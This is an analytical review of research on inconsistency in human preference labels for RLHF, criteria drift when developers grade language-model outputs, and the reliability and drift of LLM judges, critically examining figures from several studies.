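Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including labels that the published versions had averaged or left out. They called a pair "diverging" if labelers preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. Agreement between labelers, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

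They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes. These were the most common:

| Difference between the answers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Interpretation of an unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style, in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
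| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Sensible people could prefer either answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not from mistakes.

This probably overstates what the labels can show. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the labelers, and each labeler had judged each pair only once. The necklace answers differ greatly in length, so length is a plausible thing to disagree about, but this doesn't show that anybody has a lasting preference for short answers. A person who likes brevity on Monday and detail on Friday could leave the same data behind. (Three of the researchers also had some trouble agreeing on the causes,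 with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.)

Standard reward models' scores mostly don't reflect this kind of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's averaged scores, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when labelers agreed on which was better, and by 1.22 points when they were divided. Training a language model on such scores pushes it strongly towards one answer even when labelers were split.

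### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like it when an assistant uses personal information about them, includes a small test of self-consistency. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past questions, and only one of the answers drew on their stored memories. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices.

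| First judgment | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

With only 75 comparisons, the true rate of unchanged answers could plausibly be between about 57 and 79 per cent, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. Some of the 24 changes may not be reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same", and a move from a slight preference to a tie presumably counts as a change.

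Still, 68 per cent is low enough to cast doubt on the usual interpretation of disagreement as a difference between people. If two labelers had the same tastes and each repeated their own choices 68 per cent of the time, they would also agree with each other only 68 per cent of the time, provided their slips were independent. That is below the 71 to 77 per cent in the agreement studies. The tasks are too different to compare the numbers closely, but much of the apparent difference between labelers may come from each person choosing differently on different occasions.

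The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on strong preferences. This makes sense if weak preferences are mostly noise, but they are also the boundary cases, where we would expect a changing standard to show up. Stiennon and colleagues had tried something similar in 2020 and found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better than no labels.

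### Similar prompts and conflicting scores

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels express no preference at all. They draw on survey research, particularly a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were hardly related. Converse called such answers non-attitudes, meaning that people had no opinion but answered because someone had asked.

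Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar inconsistencies in two datasets. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
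|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

Some people gave very different scores to identical or nearly identical items. In PRISM, one person saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the greeting "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one person gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

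The researchers sorted 44 cases from PRISM by hand. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including one involving a greeting, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form only when asked. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the question. Only one seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion.

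They also argue that inconsistency affects the collective verdict. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the labelers gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. They report that the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts when they left out the less consistent labelers.

### How much the counts can bear

Many of the "inconsistent" pairs aren't repeats. Of the 136 in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers. In the other 70, the person scored two different answers to the same question, and it is consistent to like one more than the other. An appendix with a much larger pool of PRISM pairs supports this. The share of inconsistent pairs there is about 54 per cent for loosely similar prompts and 55 per cent for identical ones. If people were reacting to small differences between prompts, the share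 should have been lower for identical prompts.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Its 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, a request for the personal details of schoolchildren should score higher than a question about how a school records grades. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the labeler was right by the researchers' own standard, giving a clearly higher score to the prompt they considered more harmful. A stricter count in the same paper gives 78 strongly inconsistent cases out of 673, or 11.6 per cent. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points, which is still a lot but about half the headline rate.

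The 15-point threshold is also lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores. If the differences follow a bell curve around zero, about 32 per cent of them exceed one standard deviation, whatever its size.

The 44 cases can't show how common inconsistency is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for having scores at least 15 points apart. To estimate self-consistency, we would also need to know how many identical answers got nearly the same score twice. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and the judgment involved in sorting the cases. Some of the result also follows from the definitions. The researchers asked whether anybody could plausibly have a stable preference about greetings, thanks and similar content, and classed all 18 cases with such content as non-attitudes.

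The finding about flipped verdicts depends on a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't use repeated or similar items. For labeler a and theme t, such as self-harm or privacy, it is

Inconsistency(a, t) = Var(a's scores in theme t) / E[Var(a's scores in random sets of the same size)]

A low value means the labeler gave similar scores to all the prompts in a theme. But prompts within a theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. Suppose one labeler scores five prompts about self-harm 95, 100, 100, 90 and 95, and another scores them 20, 60, 80, 40 and 100. The variances are 14 and 800. If random sets of each person's scores have a variance of 900, their ratios are 0.02 and 0.89. By this measure the second labeler is far less consistent, but they may be making finer distinctions and might give exactly the same scores next week. The first labeler also has a higher average, and scores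 close to 100 have little room to vary, which could explain at least part of the link between inconsistency and lower harm scores.

The figure of 18.6 per cent is puzzling. According to the appendix, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the labelers voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half voted. If PluriHarms has 150 prompts, 18.6 per cent corresponds to the sum of the two counts, and keeping only the more consistent half flipped about 11 per cent. Some verdicts near the cutoff would also flip if half of the labelers were picked at random, so a comparison with random halves would show how many flips inconsistency causes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues used a different filter, leaving out the workers who agreed least with others, and found that it did not help their reward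 model.

Inconsistent scores may also matter less for a reward model than they seem to. If someone becomes more generous and scores both answers 20 points higher, they still prefer the same answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores. Changes in the scores of single items can therefore exaggerate how often people would reverse a comparison.

The greeting's three scores still don't make sense, but Ghafouri and colleagues have shown only that people sometimes score the same thing very differently, not how often. We also can't tell from their analysis whether anyone's standard moved, because they used the size of each difference and ignored its sign. A person who gave the greeting 10, then 50, then 100 may have been growing more generous, but that wouldn't explain the order 50, 100, 10. To test for drift, one would subtract each person's earlier scores from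 their later ones and check whether the average differs from zero.

### Competing explanations

Several processes could produce these data, and they predict different things when the same person judges the same pair again.

| Explanation | Repeated judgments | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Change in both directions, even on easy pairs | Fewer changes when labelers take more care |
| Different values | Mostly stay the same | People still disagree when the instructions are precise |
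| Different readings of "helpful" | Mostly stay the same | Disagreement shrinks when the instructions define the word |
| No settled preference | Change in both directions | Wording, order or context affects the choice |
| A shifting category | Change mostly in one direction, on boundary cases | More changes when more labeling lies in between |

Inattention is the simplest explanation for the inconsistent judgments of the greeting, since few people read a reply like "Hi there!" closely. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on the content. But someone can pass a few checks and still skim a greeting, and people may well skim some kinds of content more than others. Inattention also doesn't always look random over time. In the image-labeling data behind *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, one person improved over the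 first few trials, was almost perfect for most of the session, then got worse and partly recovered.

Asking labelers to judge the same items again can't show whether they disagree because they have different values or because they read the instructions differently. One labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both may apply their reading consistently for months. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks would miss this, and suggest interviewing labelers about what they think the word means. If labelers want different things, a developer might build models that adapt to the user, but if they only understood the instructions differently, the developer should write clearer instructions.

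A labeler can also switch between readings. The two scores for the reply about Kanye West fit someone who judged it by balance on one occasion and by frankness on the other. This would be concept evolution if the person had come to think frankness matters more and applied that view from then on, but we can't tell from two scores.

### Would a better noise model be enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that the field already has tools for this. A reward model can have separate parameters for each labeler, or for items that are especially hard to judge, instead of assuming that everyone has the same preferences and makes the same random errors. It can also predict a range of scores for an answer rather than a single score. Zhang and colleagues built models that predict a range, and these were better than standard models at identifying pairs that people disagree on, with an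 AUC 0.16 higher.

Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the causes of inconsistency need different treatments, and a single noise model would not distinguish between them. A developer should discard a label that carries no information but keep one that is informative about a particular wording. They add that inconsistent labelers tended to give lower harm scores, which ordinary noise models don't predict. The first argument is stronger because the second relies on the questionable measure of inconsistency.

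A shifting category presents a further difficulty. One could let the scores depend on the labeler a and the time t:

P(a prefers A to B at time t) = σ(r(A, a, t) − r(B, a, t))

With enough repeated judgments, this model could recover the change in the locked car example, estimating a difference of 2.20 from the early labels and −0.85 from the late ones. But it can't determine which of these the language model should learn, since the later standard isn't necessarily better. The requester has to decide, and the richer model helps mainly by showing that a decision is needed.

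### Has anyone seen preferences drift?

In their 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI checked for "labeler drift", a gradual shift in the criteria that labelers used. Most batches included some comparisons between an early model's summaries and the reference summaries that came with the posts. If labelers began to choose the reference summaries more or less often, their preferences had probably changed. The researchers report that this rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

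This is evidence against a large shift shared by the labelers, at least one that would favor one source of summaries over the other. It can't rule out changes that cancel out across labelers. The labelers also had unusually good support, including feedback during training and a chat room where they could discuss hard cases with the researchers, and the project dismissed the lowest performers. Crowdworkers who get no feedback might drift more.

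Other evidence is indirect. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a study of people who gave live feedback to game-playing programs, suggests that they reward mere attempts early in training and later expect results, much like the people who trained the virtual dog. It supports this by showing that similar stretches of play often got quite different scores. Random scoring would also produce such differences, so a decline in scores for similar play over the session would be more convincing evidence.

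Timestamps could help detect drift, though they are easy to misread. In the Setswana sentiment data from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all labelers had judged within a minute of one another, and 33 points lower when their judgments were more than a day apart. The long gaps were concentrated in later batches, when the labelers were also under academic pressure, so the drop may not be due to drift. In preference datasets, a change of vendor partway through a project could also look like drift, because the verdicts might become more cautious even if no labeler changed their mind. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labelers from one company tended to give firm verdicts, while those from another more often called an answer only slightly better. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the companies' training or differences in prompt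 difficulty may be responsible.

Concept evolution in preference data is mostly an inference so far. Researchers have observed that labelers disagree with each other and often fail to repeat their own choices, and that developers revise the labeling instructions. Nobody seems to have shown that labeling moved a labeler's standard for a better answer in a consistent direction, and the one project that checked for a common shift found none. The argument for expecting such shifts is an analogy with judgments of web pages, search results and colored dots, where the evidence for shifting standards is much stronger. The analogy is reasonable because "better" is at least as vague as "relevant" and labelers rarely get feedback on their judgments.

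Public data limit further study of how a person's labels change. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms partly because more widely used datasets lack the repeated items or timing data their analysis needs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that datasets do not reliably identify labelers and usually lack records of what they saw earlier. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges developers to release each person's labels instead of averages, as HelpSteer2 now does. The aim is to preserve differences between people, but individual labels would also be the starting point for studying change within a person.

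Repeated comparisons can reveal drift, but the order of the responses has to be planned. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. A study of preferences would do better to reverse only half of the repeats, because if all were reversed, a person who favors whichever answer comes first would seem to have changed their mind.

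The direction of a change also needs a definition. "A" and "B" are arbitrary names, unlike "cat" and "not cat", which mean the same thing for every photo, so a count of changes from A to B is not meaningful across pairs. The researcher has to choose a property in advance, such as length or caution, and count how often people switch towards the answer that has more of it. In the memory study, that property could be personal information, which one answer in every pair contains and the other does not. If all 24 changes were switches between the two answers, a split of 18 to 6 would have been enough to suggest that people were coming to like personal answers either more or less, but the study reports only how many choices changed.

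## Criteria that form while people grade model outputs

Researchers mostly have to infer shifts in a labeler's standard from preference datasets, but they have seen them more directly among developers who grade language model outputs for their own applications. Suppose a developer prompts a model to summarize customers' emails. To find out how often the summaries are good, the developer needs criteria, such as "mentions the order number". But many criteria occur to people only when they read a bad summary.

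People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this circular dependence "criteria drift". They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks.

### How EvalGen turns grades into checks

EvalGen uses GPT-4 to propose criteria in ordinary language based on the developer's prompt. The developer can edit, delete or add to these criteria. For each one, the developer also chooses whether to check it with a short program, which is good at counting words, or with another language model, which can judge whether a text sounds friendly.

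GPT-4 then writes several candidate pass/fail checks for each criterion. While EvalGen runs them, the developer grades a sample of outputs with a thumbs up or down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches these grades, and a report card shows how closely it matches. Developers can also grade at least five outputs before they choose any criteria.

Shankar and colleagues measure the match with two rates. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one check fails, and the false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that at least one check fails. They combine the two as

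alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + 1 − FFR)

If a developer gives 8 outputs a thumbs down and 12 a thumbs up, and the checks fail 6 of the bad ones and 3 of the good ones, coverage is 0.75, the FFR is 0.25, and alignment is 0.75.

This formula treats every grade as equally valid. If the developer relaxes a criterion after ten outputs, a check that applies the relaxed version will contradict some of the first ten grades and get a lower score, unless the developer revises those grades. A thumbs down in EvalGen also doesn't indicate which criterion the output failed.

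Before the user study, the researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, which selects criteria without human input. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73 per cent of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49 per cent. Each set also wrongly failed 39 per cent of the good ones. On 84 summaries of medical calls, each method caught only a third of the bad outputs, though EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five. Choosing the criteria by hand helped, but the checks were still far from reliable.

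### What nine developers did

Nine people who had built applications with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The model's task was to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe them. The prompt told the model not to extract hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required extracted entities to be proper nouns and gave a thumbs down to any output that broke this rule. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

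Hashtags caused a different problem. When a tweet contained "#Nike", the model sometimes returned "#Nike" and sometimes just "Nike". One participant began to wonder whether the version without the symbol was acceptable. A second didn't want Nike extracted at all, and a third wanted it without the symbol. The second and third participants got the same check, which only looked for the "#" character, so it matched only the third participant's grades. More grades would not have helped the second participant, because none of the candidate checks rejected both "#Nike" and "Nike".

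One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. This would have raised the participant's score on a test of self-consistency, even though the grades no longer matched the participant's opinion.

The participants mostly liked EvalGen, and eight of the nine were pleased with the criteria it suggested. They were less sure that the finished checks matched their grades, giving ratings from 1 to 6 on a scale of 1 to 7, with an average of 3.8. One participant suggested that EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

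### How much nine people can show

Shankar and colleagues defend the small sample by citing research that as few as five participants can reveal a lot about a tool's usability. That is a fair argument when the aim is to find out whether a behavior occurs. If a third of developers behave in a certain way, the chance that at least one of nine will do so is 1 − (2/3)⁹, or 97 per cent. But nine participants are too few to estimate how common the behavior is, since a result of five out of nine is compatible with anything from about 21 to 86 per cent of similar developers.

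The participants had also answered a Twitter post about "who validates the validators", so they probably thought about criteria more than most developers do. Thinking aloud may have encouraged them to question their criteria. Nobody checked whether the later criteria were better, or whether the participants would still have held them a week later.

The paper's strongest claim is that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people judge outputs. Nine people working on one task can't establish that, since they might have settled on a list after another hour. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria seemed to change to fit whatever the model produced. They compare the situation to a court that keeps getting new cases. But the experts who labeled concepts in a textbook added no rules to their codebook after the ninth round, so some lists do settle when the material stays much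 the same.

### Criteria before and after seeing outputs

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, separated the two stages that EvalGen's users had mixed. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each participant got three prompts from their field, such as a request for dietary advice from someone with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria after reading only the prompt. Participants then read three models' answers and revised or added to their criteria. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same.

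The average numbers of criteria for the nutrition prompts show how the groups differed:

| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians, before → after | Lay users, before → after | Models, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding | 0 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
| Layout | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
| Facts about nutrition | 5.0 → 4.2 | 5.4 → 2.4 | 10.0 → 6.4 |
| Managing a diet | 3.4 → 3.6 | 2.2 → 1.4 | 3.6 → 8.2 |
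| Asking follow-up questions | 2.6 → 0.6 | 0 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |

The "after" figures count only criteria that people added or revised at that stage. The drop in criteria about follow-up questions may therefore mean that the dietitians had little to add on the subject, rather than that they stopped caring about it.

Dietitians began with professional standards, such as limits on added sugar, and considered readability only after reading answers. Lay users cared about layout from the start, and after reading the answers they asked for things they had overlooked, such as a calorie threshold. The models mostly turned whatever the answers contained into criteria. When an answer multiplied both sides of an equation by 4, for example, one model added the criterion that a response should identify this as the next step.

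People also identified what was wrong or missing in the outputs, which the models didn't. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it. The new criteria from people and models sometimes conflicted directly. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, while a model's criterion required a breakdown of the steps that followed.

But people also copied features of the answers. A dietitian who read an answer that opened with a verdict on a breakfast cereal added the criterion that a response should give its verdict right away. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is real criteria drift or something more like overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training examples. They recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs.

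That would protect the experts' first thoughts, but the rule against the paleo diet came from reading an answer. A safer approach is to keep the first list, date it, and record which output prompted each later addition. Someone can then decide whether the output exposed a real gap in the list or just had an attractive layout.

The study doesn't show that the answers caused all of these changes. The dietitians might have turned to readability anyway if they had spent another quarter of an hour with the prompt alone. A comparison group that did so could test this. Researchers could also show different answers to different groups and see whether their criteria differed.

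In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbots' answers over two rounds became more familiar with the criteria, but not necessarily more accurate. In one case they seemed to value length and apparent effort more than factual accuracy.

### When the items change as well

Criteria drift resembles concept evolution in most ways. A participant who relaxed the rule about proper nouns had earlier grades that still followed the old rule, much like the cat labeler after the lion. Structured labeling could help here too, since a developer could put all the hashtag cases in one group and decide about them together.

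A developer grades outputs in order to change the prompt or the model, which changes the outputs they grade next, whereas the cat photos stayed the same whatever the labeler decided. The new outputs may fail in new ways and suggest new criteria, which lead to further changes. A list of criteria that covered last month's outputs may therefore have gaps today, even if the developer hasn't changed their mind.

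The developer can also adapt the criteria to the model. Requiring most entities to be proper nouns, instead of all of them, might be a sensible correction to a rule that was too strict or a way of accepting what the model could manage, and the grades look the same in both cases.

Improving the model could push standards the other way. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people rejected more of the ambiguous research proposals once clearly unethical ones became rare. If developers react similarly, then as the obvious failures disappear, they will start to reject outputs they used to accept, and the share of bad grades will fall more slowly than the number of old failures. None of the studies of criteria drift described here tested this.

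When the outputs and the criteria both change, scores are as hard to compare over time as Google's search ratings. Suppose 60 of 100 outputs pass when every entity has to be a proper noun. The developer relaxes the rule to "most", rewrites the prompt, and finds that 80 of 100 new outputs pass. If 77 of the old outputs also pass under the relaxed rule, only three points of the 20-point gain come from the new prompt. The same problem can occur in training when a developer revises the rubric (the written list of criteria used to score outputs) partway through. Saving some early outputs and scoring them again with the new rubric would show how much of the change in scores came from the revision.

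Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used a repeated item for this purpose. They had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas twice, usually a few weeks apart. In between, they adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first ratings and used it to choose the second set of ideas. They included one human-written idea both times without telling the participants.

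The second set of AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points. After subtracting each participant's change on the repeated idea, the second set scored 0.16 points lower.

These results don't fully support the paper's title. The rise for the repeated idea was not statistically significant (the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01), so the researchers' standards may not have drifted in any common direction. The interval for the corrected difference runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real improvement is still possible. Each correction also relied on a single idea, which people rated quite inconsistently. The intraclass correlation for their repeated scores was only 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their score exactly. The study gives stronger evidence that a gain of 0.29 means little without a repeated item for comparison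 than that scientists' standards drifted.

### Handing the grading to a model

When a language model grades outputs instead of a person, researchers call it a judge. It doesn't get tired, and as with labeling, it can quickly redo old work when a criterion changes. If the model and its instructions stay fixed and it grades each output separately, earlier outputs can't affect how it grades later ones, which removes an important cause of concept evolution.

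It doesn't make the judge's answers identical from one run to the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. If a judge gives its minority verdict with probability f, and there are no ties, two runs agree with probability

(1 − f)² + f²

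For f = 0.2 this is only 68 per cent, and each judge exceeded that value on 8 of the 29 pairs. The pairs were deliberately close, so verdicts on ordinary comparisons should be more stable. About a third of the close pairs got the same verdict every time. The order of the two answers varied at random, so some reversals may also reflect a preference for one position.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found similar problems with three openly available models. The most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3 per cent of the conversations it compared. In another task, the models judged whether summaries were faithful to news articles. The table gives their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on faithful summaries and on unfaithful ones.

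| Judge | One run | Majority of three runs | Randomness switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Switching off the randomness, which is meant to make a judge give the same answer each time, didn't make the judges more accurate. They repeated the same mistakes. A majority vote helped a little, as we would expect if some of the errors were independent.

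Averaging can make scores quite stable. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 plans for a space mission five times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.75 for a single run and 0.94 for the average of five. Whether the remaining noise matters depends on the size of the differences the developer cares about. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its judge's scoring ten times and found little variation. But the variation was about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking, so the fourth-place model might not be better than the fifth. Stronger judges now exist and may be steadier.

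A more basic limitation is that somebody still has to decide what the judge should look for. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) compared the instructions that three papers gave judges for rating the "fluency" of summaries from the same benchmark. One paper used the benchmark's own definition but confused a lack of fluency with "disfluency", a speech disorder. Another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none. The papers used scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. With these differences, even a perfectly consistent judge would have measured something slightly different in each paper.

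A model judge may not apply a criterion as defined, even if the definition is careful. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that models often interpret a criterion differently from its definition and mix up separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. Checking one model with another won't necessarily reveal this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that judges can come to agree with one another while moving away from human judgment, for example if they all prefer fluent answers to accurate ones.

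### Keeping track of criteria and judges

A tool can make changes in criteria visible even if it can't prevent them. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, which helps people score large collections of texts. A language model compares about a quarter of all possible pairs of texts and gives reasons for each comparison. The software then assigns the scores that contradict these comparisons least, and turns the reasons into a list of criteria and rules that the user can edit. It saves a snapshot after each change and shows which scores the change affected.

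In a test on descriptions of casualties, Attune matched clinicians' scores in 86 per cent of cases when it had a written rubric, compared with 78 per cent for an automatically improved prompt with the same information. It is less certain that the criteria show how the model judges because, as Chopra and colleagues point out, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

Their two user studies gave mixed evidence of criteria drift. Twelve practitioners who tried an early version without a list of criteria discovered their criteria gradually, much like EvalGen's users. But eight experts who used the finished tool checked the list early, added or deleted a few criteria, and rarely returned to it. They kept changing the rules and individual scores, so they were still refining their standards to some extent.

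Perhaps a list drawn from the whole collection covers most of what people would otherwise find one text at a time. One expert said that without such a list it is easy to be too harsh on the first few essays. But the experts may have accepted a plausible list too readily, and they had only 35 to 40 minutes. Attune also can't suggest a quality that none of the texts has, whereas dietitians reading bad advice can ask for something that every answer left out.

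Attune can also preserve old judgments. When a user drags a text to a new score, the software treats that score as fixed in later rounds. It also measures accuracy against the user's own scores. If the user later changes their mind, Attune will keep using the old score and count agreement with it as a success until the user corrects it.

The judge may change too. Developers often use it through an online service, and the provider can replace the model without telling them. A lower average score may then mean a stricter judge instead of a worse application. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes distinguishing these cases with anchors, a fixed set of outputs that people have already scored. The judge scores an anchor at regular intervals among the new outputs. A worse application can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores for them changes, the judge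 must have changed.

The monitor has to avoid false alarms even though it checks the data constantly. Li found that the usual method, repeating a significance test after every new score, raised an alarm in 75 per cent of runs where nothing had changed. Li's method works like a series of bets, starting with one unit of imaginary money and betting at each anchor that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts.

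When an alarm about the application goes off, the monitor waits a while, and if the anchors also trigger an alarm, it attributes the first alarm to the judge. In tests, it detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. It also correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs where stricter instructions had lowered the application's scores.

The human scores on the anchors still come from one version of the criteria. If the developer deliberately relaxes a rule in the judge's instructions, the monitor will correctly flag that the judge has changed, but the developer needs to update the anchors' scores, not the judge. If the developer's idea of a good answer has changed and the instructions haven't, the monitor will flag nothing. To detect that change, the developer would have to rescore some anchors without looking at the old scores.
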